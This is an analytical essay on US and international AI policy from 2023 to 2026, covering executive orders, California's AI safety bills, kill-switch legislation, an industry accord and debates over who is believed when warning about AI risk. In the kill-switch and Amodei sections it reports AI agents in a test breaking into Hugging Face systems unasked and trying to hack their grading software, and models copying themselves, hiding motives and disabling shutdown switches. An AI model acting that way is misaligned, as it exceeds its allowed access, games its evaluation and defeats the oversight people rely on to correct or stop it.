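President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require companies to tell the government when they trained an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of its safety tests. Nearly every model of the time fell below that threshold. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the "dangerous" order, saying it "hinders AI Innovation" and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas".

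Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day, as he had promised, so the decision came after the rhetoric and matched it. But the document that revoked it cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, most of them unrelated to technology. A new president undoing his predecessor's work explains that list better than any view about AI. The order that replaced Biden's three days later set the goal of "global AI dominance" and called for systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump's officials were objecting to left-wing politics at least as much as to fear of AI.

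They also kept more of the safety work than their language suggests. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained about smothering AI in bureaucracy, but it also told a government centre to test the most advanced models for national-security risks and recommended research on how to understand and control them. Officials who thought these hazards were imaginary would have had no reason to look for them. But companies no longer had a duty to report and could decide for themselves what to share.

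That government centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February, three days after Vance's speech in Paris.

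The timing of the British name change looks suspicious, and ministers were certainly keen to please Washington, but they had published a plan for economic growth through AI a month earlier. They said the new name reflected the institute's focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that it would not deal with bias or free speech. The institute continued to test models for dangerous capabilities. Both countries dropped the word "safety" but kept most of the testing, so the framing may have affected what officials called the work more than what they did.

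### California's two bills

California offers a better test, because the same governor decided on two AI safety bills a year apart. In August 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against mass deaths and other disasters. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the bill on an illusion of existential risk spread by "delusional think-tanks". OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state.

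Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", but he did not call the bill's supporters fearful. He wrote that he agreed with the bill's sponsor that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He mainly objected that the bill covered models according to their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He thought this might create a "false sense of security" while smaller models caused harm.

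That objection is an odd reason to have no law, since the obvious remedy for a bill that covers too few dangerous models is to cover more. Newsom also mentioned that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. Opposition from these companies and several Democrats in Congress is a more likely explanation for the veto than LeCun's remarks.

Newsom then sought advice from a group of academics, among them Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. They recommended transparency, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, a bill built around it.

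| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Fullest duties for developers that pass 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write one, and release no model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish one and follow it |
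| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down completely | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalties | A share of the cost of the computing used for training | $1 million per violation |

The framing does not seem to have controlled the outcome. SB 1047 had failed, and by 2025 the White House itself was calling caution timid, yet California wrote catastrophic risk into law with SB 53, and New York's governor signed a similar bill that December. But the industry's resistance clearly affected the content. SB 53 left out the provisions of SB 1047 that would have cost developers most, and Anthropic endorsed it.

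### The attempt to stop state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Many supporters of this moratorium had ridiculed the idea of a moratorium on AI. Chow (2025) reported in Time that industry insiders had been pushing the provision for months, arguing that conflicting state laws would stifle innovation. This argument about cost is reasonable, since a small company may well struggle to follow 50 sets of rules, but most of the federal alternatives proposed at the time contained no rules.

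On 3 June, a senator who opposed the moratorium said on the Senate floor that Congress could solve the problem by passing a national law, but that there was "no appetite on the Republican side" for even discussing one (Congressional Record, 2025).

Some Republican senators also opposed the moratorium. Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025) reports that Rand Paul of Kentucky had joined Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri. Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main Senate champion, tried to win Blackburn over with exceptions for child safety and for a Tennessee law, popular with the country music industry, against using AI to copy an artist's voice. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* also quotes a letter from Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued a chatbot company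 over her son's suicide. She wrote that a moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Blackburn abandoned the compromise, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

The vote is the clearest decision against the framing, although it was not a vote for caution about AI in general. Senators were defending children, musicians and the powers of their own states, and few of them had to take a position on existential risk. Unlike people who warn of future catastrophe, Garcia and her allies could also point to a victim.

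In early December 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried again to pass a similar ban, this time in the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Because a president can't cancel state laws by decree, the order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome laws. Its stated reason was that AI companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". This closely matches the growth half of the framing, but it also matches what the companies had been asking for.

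Blackburn had her own proposals for regulating AI. In April 2026 the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a lobby group for lower taxes and less regulation, attacked them in *Profile in Cowardice* (2026) as reflecting "an excessively timid and fearful view of technology". This is a clear example of the framing, but it came nine months after the vote she had helped to win. The state laws have also survived. In December 2026 Smith still described a national patchwork in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) and expected the midterm elections to leave it in place.

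### Rogue agents and the emergency button

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Members of Congress responded within days. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain a way to shut them down, and would let three senior federal officials step in if a system was causing harm. According to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, another bipartisan pair introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for identifying AI agents, monitoring them and revoking their network access.

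The shutdown proposal has a technical weakness, because a law can require a switch before anybody knows how to build one that a clever model can't defeat. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already been caught copying themselves, hiding their motives and disabling switches. Bill Gates objected for the opposite reason, saying that no AI could yet seize computers and resist being turned off. He thought the debate showed "how nontechnical various people are", and wanted mandatory monitoring instead. His remark is rude, but he was proposing a different safety rule, so it would be wrong to count him as an opponent of caution.

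On 16 September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would require a shutdown mechanism in any advanced model sold in the United States but leave the companies to operate it. Under unanimous consent, a bill passes without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Rand Paul objected, which blocked the bill, so it is not known how the other 99 senators would have voted.

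Paul objected mostly to the bill's scope and the process behind it. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The next day he called it "crazy" for senators to impose rules on a whole industry in a single day. Congress could address the concern about prescriptions by defining an advanced model narrowly, as California did with its computing threshold. Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, but Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay.

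Paul did warn that Congress might kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology, as Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* (2026) reports. But he had also opposed the federal moratorium on state AI laws a year earlier. Since he rejected both measures, he was more likely objecting to federal power than defending the AI industry from frightened people.

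The framing matters more in explaining why Kennedy had to use such a fragile procedure. Republican leaders could have scheduled an ordinary debate and vote. *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (Lower, 2026) reports that they instead urged calm and dismissed AI fearmongering as a political "hoax," the word Trump was using. Kennedy told Fox News that there was "no appetite in my caucus" to do anything (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). In this case, the people who controlled the decision used the framing at the time, and their actions were consistent with it.

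The case is still not conclusive, because the lack of appetite in Congress for AI safeguards was much older than the talk of a hoax. Opponents of the moratorium had complained of it in almost the same words in June 2025. It was also not confined to Republicans. In 2023, when Democrats controlled the Senate, Chuck Schumer brought technology executives to meet senators and draw up a plan for AI, but Congress still passed no safeguards. The framing probably gave Republican leaders a respectable reason to keep doing nothing, rather than changing their minds.

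The charge of hysteria also came from the left that week. House Democrats were asking Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the September recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). In the left-wing magazine article *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because they were burning through investors' money, and asked why Democrats should panic when they could use existing laws. Existing law is a serious alternative for fraud or monopoly, but it's less obviously useful against an agent that breaks out of a laboratory, unless it's enough for a court to rule after the fact.

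### The accord of 29 September

Thirteen days after Paul's objection, Trump brought the heads of the largest AI companies to the White House to sign an accord. The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia and Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls worked, and have a board committee review the results.

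Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it. The companies had already taken or promised some of its steps. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Amodei, standing with the president, said the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion.

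Earlier the same day, Trump had promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and would not support calls for guardrails. He then signed a document saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Auditors would have nothing to find if fear of AI were merely a hoax, so on this occasion the policy partly contradicted the framing that accompanied it. The framing may have influenced the policy's form, since a voluntary promise let Trump respond to public alarm without admitting that the alarm justified a law. The companies had their own reasons to prefer a voluntary promise, and the Hugging Face break-in was why a response was needed.

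The week before, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump played down the agreement, saying he hadn't wanted to do anything because America was leading. But his government had made it, and it is a small example of the international coordination that supporters of caution had been asking for.

### What the industry's money bought

In August 2025, more than a year before the midterm elections, the venture firm a16z, Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured strict AI rules. Its first named target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law, who was running for Congress. Advertisements by its allies attacked him over his former job at Palantir, whose software immigration officers use. Political strategists choose messages they think will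 move votes, and these strategists evidently did not expect New York Democrats to reject Bores for being too afraid of AI.

AI companies disagreed about policy and funded both sides. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, called the result an "overwhelming message rejecting Big Tech". He has an interest in saying so, and midterms usually go against the president's party whatever the issue. Still, a large fund could not protect the majority that had kept AI bills off the floor.

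Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and plan to introduce many AI bills. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan of Massachusetts will propose independent testing of leading models and clearer liability for the harm they cause. Schumer, who is likely to lead the Senate, listed consumers' electricity bills among his priorities. Zoe Lofgren of California, who hopes to chair the House science committee, wants "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation". She opposed SB 1047 in 2024, partly because she thought it concentrated on hypothetical risks. Bernie Sanders goes further and calls for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

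Few of these plans are likely to become law soon. Trump promised before the election to be "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. But Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, thinks the chance of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate", because Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year, and a crisis might win Republican support. Democrats will also be able to summon executives to testify.

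The White House has not changed course since the election. Trump offered to work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI. In November, email, banking and air travel suffered a run of failures, which officials said were unrelated and not a cyberattack. Vance said afterward that he didn't see a crisis coming but the government had to "be prepared for everything", which was more cautious than the remarks he is known for from Paris. The outgoing Congress has held hearings, and in early December Huang admitted to senators that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China, according to a headline accompanying the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026).

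### China, money, party and accidents

Officials most often justify speed by pointing to China. That rivalry surely makes any president reluctant to slow American companies down, but it can't explain why policy changed in January 2025, because it already existed under Biden. He restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022 and demanded safety tests from American companies a year later, evidently seeing no contradiction. The Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed Washington with a cheap and capable model in January 2025, but only after Trump had replaced Biden's AI order.

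Trump's decisions also fit poorly with a race in which there is "no second place". In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for a share of the revenue. Supporters argued that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Even if they are right, a government that delays safety rules for fear of losing to China while allowing these sales must have some other motive too.

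Money explains the content of several decisions better than their timing. The state moratorium, the narrowing of the California bills and the voluntary accord all gave large developers something they wanted. But despite their money, the developers lost badly in the Senate in July 2025, when Republicans had their own reasons to vote no. Money seems to have the most influence on questions that few voters are following.

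Party alignment is the strongest explanation for 2025, though AI became a partisan issue late. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a January 2026 study by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines how this happened, using a survey of 129 state legislative offices in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022 and four debates over AI regulations enacted in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. The study found broad support in both parties, even for fairly intrusive rules. Neither party yet owned the issue, legislators deferred to academics who seemed neutral, and the companies whose business AI would disrupt sometimes supported regulation.

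Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn such an issue partisan:

- rival definitions of the problem, for instance as a matter of civil rights or of competition with other countries;
- the policy tools on offer, since a study group offends nobody while a new regulator revives old arguments about the size of government;
- the people who take part, because legislators may trust a professor but not a civil rights group or a technology executive;
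- the area of policy in which the issue lands, such as policing or education, where the parties may already have fixed positions.

Advocates can use what the study calls "subsystem shopping", presenting a bill as part of whichever policy area gives it the best chance of passing. A rule on algorithms might pass easily if presented as an insurance measure but fail if presented as a racial justice measure. According to the study, cooperation became harder as AI became tied to policy areas associated with one party, as lobbyists organised, and as stronger proposals replaced mild ones.

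In this scheme, calling caution timid would be a way of defining the problem, which is one of four triggers. We can't tell from the study how large its effect was. The survey and the cases end in 2022, before most voters or legislators had used a chatbot. The researchers also chose only bills that passed, which makes cooperation look easier than it was, and only about 2% of the offices they wrote to replied. But the scheme fits later events. The Senate's vote to protect state laws was about children and states' rights, on which Republicans could comfortably oppose the White House. Kennedy's bill was a federal mandate on business, which many Republicans dislike on principle.

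Congress is still not completely polarised. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers "all over the map" within their own parties. Democrats were divided in June 2026 between compromise and sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Several of the safety bills have Republican sponsors. The sharpest division is between the president and his party's leaders on one side and nearly everyone else on the other.

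Incidents best explain what happened in AI policy in 2026. Bills on shutting down rogue agents followed the Hugging Face break-in almost immediately. So did a new willingness among executives to accept outside checks, after company insiders had publicly warned of catastrophe. Incidents have not yet led to a federal law. Whether they do depends on committee chairmen, party leaders and a president, and the framing has had most of its influence on these people.

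### Europe and China

European governments have talked less about timidity but have also become keener on growth. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Since August 2025 it has required the makers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. American companies had accepted similar duties voluntarily at the White House. In February 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on liability for harm done by AI. It published this decision on the day Vance spoke in Paris, so his speech can't have prompted it, and the official reason was that member states and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree. That November the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, by up to 16 months. It cited missing technical standards and the cost of compliance, and officials had worried about Europe's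 weak economic growth for years.

China has regulated AI earlier than the United States in some respects, even though it is supposedly the rival that goes ahead regardless. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules, and those whose services could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated material. Much of this regulation is censorship, and it offers little protection against a system that escapes its developers' control. But Chinese leaders present "development and security" as goals to pursue together, and Chinese companies have kept producing some of the world's best open models while complying with the rules.

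## Who is believed when they warn about AI?

Most of the people whose warnings alarmed Washington in September 2026 worked for AI companies or had just left one. People listened to them because they knew things that outsiders didn't. But they or their employers also had something to gain, and their opponents attacked them for it. Some of these attacks give good reasons to distrust a particular proposal, but few help show whether AI is dangerous.

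### A resignation and an essay

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. He said that the people building it sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sounded sensible in the press admitted their fear in private. He wrote that many at OpenAI carried on because they had not taken in the stakes, while people at Anthropic did so because they thought nobody else would act responsibly and wanted to get there first. But he thought American companies could now agree to slow down, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving the models.

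The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI act as its developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Senior staff seldom agree in public with someone who has just accused their employer of recklessness.

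Coxon's resignation made him more believable, because people rarely give up a very well-paid job for a claim they think is false. Roy Curtiss was also more believable when he changed his mind about recombinant DNA, but he had two years of experiments to support him as well. Coxon reported what his colleagues believed, and his resignation is evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that his colleagues were right.

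Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his former boss, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and that this could outrun people's ability to control it. He also cited as a reason the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that was grading them. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators that access.

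People who distrusted Amodei could still read about the break-in, which outside investigators had examined. His forecast of a swarm taking over the internet rested much more on his own judgement, so his record matters more in assessing it.

Amodei also argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when some people first proposed one, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. This is plausible for laboratory work. But he also wanted to give the public more time to deliberate, and that reason applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic was trying to catch up with OpenAI.

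Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the proposal. Their support made it harder to dismiss as one company's scheme, though it probably did less to persuade people who doubted their word. Musk had incorporated his own AI company in the same month that he signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause.

### The president's answer

On Monday 14 September President Trump posted that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" and everything else bad about AI was "a HOAX". According to Basu, he grouped it with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He then phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was on stage in Los Angeles, and told thousands of investors and founders over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over". Huang agreed that there was too much alarmism. Huang would lose chip sales in a slowdown, so anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings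 because of his interests should discount Huang's reassurance too.

Several claims in the posts conflict. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and ABC News reports him saying that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. If the danger were invented, AI would not need even that guardrail. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a criticism of their business sense, but it is also a fairly good argument that they were not warning people for profit.

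After the September accord, Trump's government also began to investigate the AI risks that had been called a hoax. By mid-October, a new body called the Super Intelligence Force had met and commissioned a report on the risks AI poses to cybersecurity, biosecurity and human control, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

### Timid, cultish or partisan

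Of the charges made against people who warn about AI, timidity fits worst. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though he thought refusing might cost him $2 million in shares. Those who stay at the companies are hardly timid either, since they are building a technology they say might kill them. Coxon accused them of the opposite fault when he called the race a "hubristic gamble".

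The charge that insiders who warn about AI belong to a cult has more substance. David Karpf, who studies the internet and politics at George Washington University, accepts that they mean what they say. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), he argues that almost everyone in AI safety belongs to the rationalist community, which he calls "essentially a cult", and that its members have talked one another into extreme conclusions. If he is right, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because fifty people who take an estimate from the same few essays add little to the opinion of one of them.

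But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, came to their fears after decades in academic computer science, not through the rationalists' online forums. Amodei (2026) made a milder version of Karpf's complaint in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January. He criticised people who treat AI risk in a "quasi-religious way" and wrote that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. He thought a backlash had been inevitable, and eight months later he was its main target.

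Critics on the right add that the safety movement is partisan. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares it with the disinformation experts whom conservatives accuse of censoring social media. The article singles out METR, the organisation that Amodei suggested as an evaluator, because its head has argued for open borders. Her views on immigration don't affect whether METR's tests are sound, and anyone who doubts a test can ask to see its methods. The charge of partisanship also fits the donors poorly, since they have given to candidates of both parties.

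### The corporate-plot dispute

Other critics say that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make money. Frightening claims might advertise a powerful product, or they might lead to rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Economists call the second result regulatory capture, which Trump's adviser David Sacks warned of in September.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) called all these stories "clearly false". He began with experts who have no stake in the AI companies, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted society to give safety research more priority. He also listed people who had left AI companies to warn about them.

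He then showed that the executives had long held these views. Amodei had no job in technology in October 2013, when he joined a long discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky about superintelligence. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could learn to cooperate. Anthropic did not exist until 2021, so a financial interest in it can't have caused these earlier beliefs, even the idea that companies could coordinate.

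Finally, Alexander argues that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company takes a considerable risk by telling cautious businesses that the software it wants to sell them might go out of control, and it also gives evidence to anyone who later sues.

This refutes the crudest version of the charge, that the warnings are only a sales pitch. But the survey records opinions, and researchers have no track record in forecasting extinction. Alexander also says that outside experts are "just as concerned" as those in the companies, without giving a matching figure for company staff. Nor is he even-handed about motives. He remarks that Yann LeCun isn't worried and runs a $3 billion AI company. But LeCun was dismissing these fears years before he founded it, so Alexander's defense of Amodei should apply to LeCun too. Amodei's early friendship with Yudkowsky is good evidence against a corporate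 plot, but it is also some evidence for Karpf's picture of a small community whose members persuaded each other.

Sincerity also does not settle whether Amodei's remedies would favour Anthropic. Karpf (2026) argued that they would in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a second article published five days after Amodei's essay. He wrote that Amodei had offered "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's best point is about the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who sit inside banks. He replied that the law requires those supervisors, and that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. He compared the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company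 collapsed.

Karpf is right that voluntary inspection is weak, but he goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei asked governments to require the same access at every leading company, and in November he published principles for legislation. The suspicion about advantage is harder to answer. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and if all the leading companies slow down together, the one in front is less likely to lose its place. That is a reason to let someone other than Anthropic write the rules, though it doesn't suggest that the agents at Hugging Face were harmless.

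Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. Hirschman would have recognised this as a claim of perversity. This version of the libertarian complaint doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so people can test it by looking at who gains control under a given rule.

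### The sceptics' case

Some sceptics made arguments about AI itself. In *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026), Lind, a writer on American politics, argued that existing law, with some changes, could deal with the dangers. He wrote that there is no "one" AI, only tools with different uses in fields such as medicine, defence and commerce, which governments should regulate separately. He thought it significant that both Trump and Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, favoured using existing laws.

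Lind's argument works well for a program that reads X-rays, because medical regulators already know how to judge it, but less well for general-purpose agents, because no single-sector regulator is responsible for them. He also overstates Khan's agreement. In the post he quotes, she said that governments "can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws".

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker disputed the hazard more directly, writing that people who fear a machine takeover confuse intelligence with the desire for power. Evolution gave humans both, he argued, but an engineer can build a system that solves problems and has no wish to dominate anyone. He also found it implausible that people clever enough to build such a machine would put it in charge of the world without testing it.

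Pinker returned to the subject in November 2026, after Alexander challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes at length from *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. He adds that Alexander and his co-writers thought 2027 the most likely year, which was then about six weeks away. His joke about the date is slightly unfair, because the killing in the scenario happens in mid-2030. But it is reasonable to ask how anyone arrives at a figure like one in three for something that has never happened.

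Pinker is right that an intelligent system need not be ambitious. However, the agents in the Hugging Face case did damage without any sign of wanting to rule, since by Amodei's account they were trying to reach the software that graded them. The case both supports and weakens Pinker's point about testing, because OpenAI was testing its models, as he expected sensible engineers to do, but the attack happened during the test.

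### Who was behind the backlash?

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a campaign group that scrutinises AI companies, tried to find out who was attacking the people who warned. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools to help run keyword searches on X, collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Each had been around for a long time and spiked just after Coxon resigned.

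Johnston traced much of the activity to an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the industry or the government. They included those of the White House, the venture firm a16z, the *All-In* podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and the political groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. He also found heavy posting by people with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who regard talk of catastrophe as industry hype.

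The study has several weaknesses:

- Johnston searched for attacks and then selected the accounts that were making them, so he can't say what share of all sceptics have ties to the industry.
- He didn't run the same search on people who support AI safety. They might turn out to be just as closely connected to each other.
- A sudden spike after a thread with 173 million views is what one would expect from a coordinated campaign, but also from many annoyed people reacting to the same news.
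- The argument about liability law is a position on policy, and counting it as an attack makes the backlash look more personal than it was.

Johnston is also a party to the dispute. He admits that well-funded groups promote the warnings too, and his conclusion that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much" is more modest than his headline.

Two later reports offer firmer evidence of organisation. In November Model Republic, which also published Johnston's study, reported in *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* that more than 80 influencers had probably been paid to share articles favourable to the industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most did not disclose any payment. But these campaigns had been running for over a year, so they don't show that anybody organised the reaction to Coxon.

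Shakeel Hashim found in Utah company filings that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action were senior executives at David Sacks's investment firm (*Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, 2026). The firm replied that it neither funds the group nor takes part in it, and that its employees may sit on boards in a personal capacity. The group had promised to spend $100 million on the midterm elections, but that money never appeared. Hashim once ran communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, so critics could question his motives too, but anyone can look up the filings.

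### Money on the other side

Safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the same elections by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). The Guardrails Alliance, a group supported by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million, while Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter. Greg Brockman of OpenAI withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because his employees revolted.

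Many safety organisations have long depended on Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run it, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company. The subject of Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) is therefore a fair one. Readers who want to know that a16z pays for attacks on regulation should also want to know who pays for the warnings. Such ties are most worrying when an organisation is supposed to judge people close to its funder, so Karpf's doubts about METR deserve an answer even from people who share Amodei's fears.

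At least some of the safety money is a response to the industry's money. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruist community, told Curi that he started giving because he saw Leading the Future raising money. He feared that politicians would be too scared of a rich opponent to say what they thought.

### People outside the two camps

The main groups in the AI safety debate have different worries and want different things. McQue's guide for the American broadcaster NPR, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), describes a range of competing voices. Headlines such as Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) instead set Amodei against Huang and imply that everyone else must side with one of them.

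| Group | Main worry | Typical demand |
|---|---|---|
| Company insiders such as Amodei | Losing control of AI that improves itself | A coordinated slowdown |
| Accelerationists and the White House | Losing growth, or the race with China | Few new rules |
| Researchers on present harms, such as Timnit Gebru | Bias, surveillance and exploitation | Holding companies to account for existing products |
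| Trade unions | Lost jobs and bargaining power | Limits on AI in contracts |
| Child-safety groups | Chatbots that harm minors | Liability and protections for children |
| Religious critics | Human dignity and the value of work | Moral limits on what companies build |
| Populists such as Steve Bannon | Unaccountable technology companies | A ban on superintelligence |
| Technical experts between the camps | Both misuse and overreaction | Better evidence and stronger defences |

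Several of these groups have achieved more than the two better-publicized camps. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from forcing them to use AI. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. Neither group had to prove anything about superintelligence. Some researchers who study present harms fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from cases like these.

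Other groups don't fit the usual division. Pope Leo XIV said in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because AI poses new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. That October Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Hinton and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, also signed it. The three probably share few other political positions, so "woke left" doesn't describe them well. Karpf fits neither camp, since he wants to slow the industry by fighting data centres but doesn't believe that superintelligence will kill anyone.

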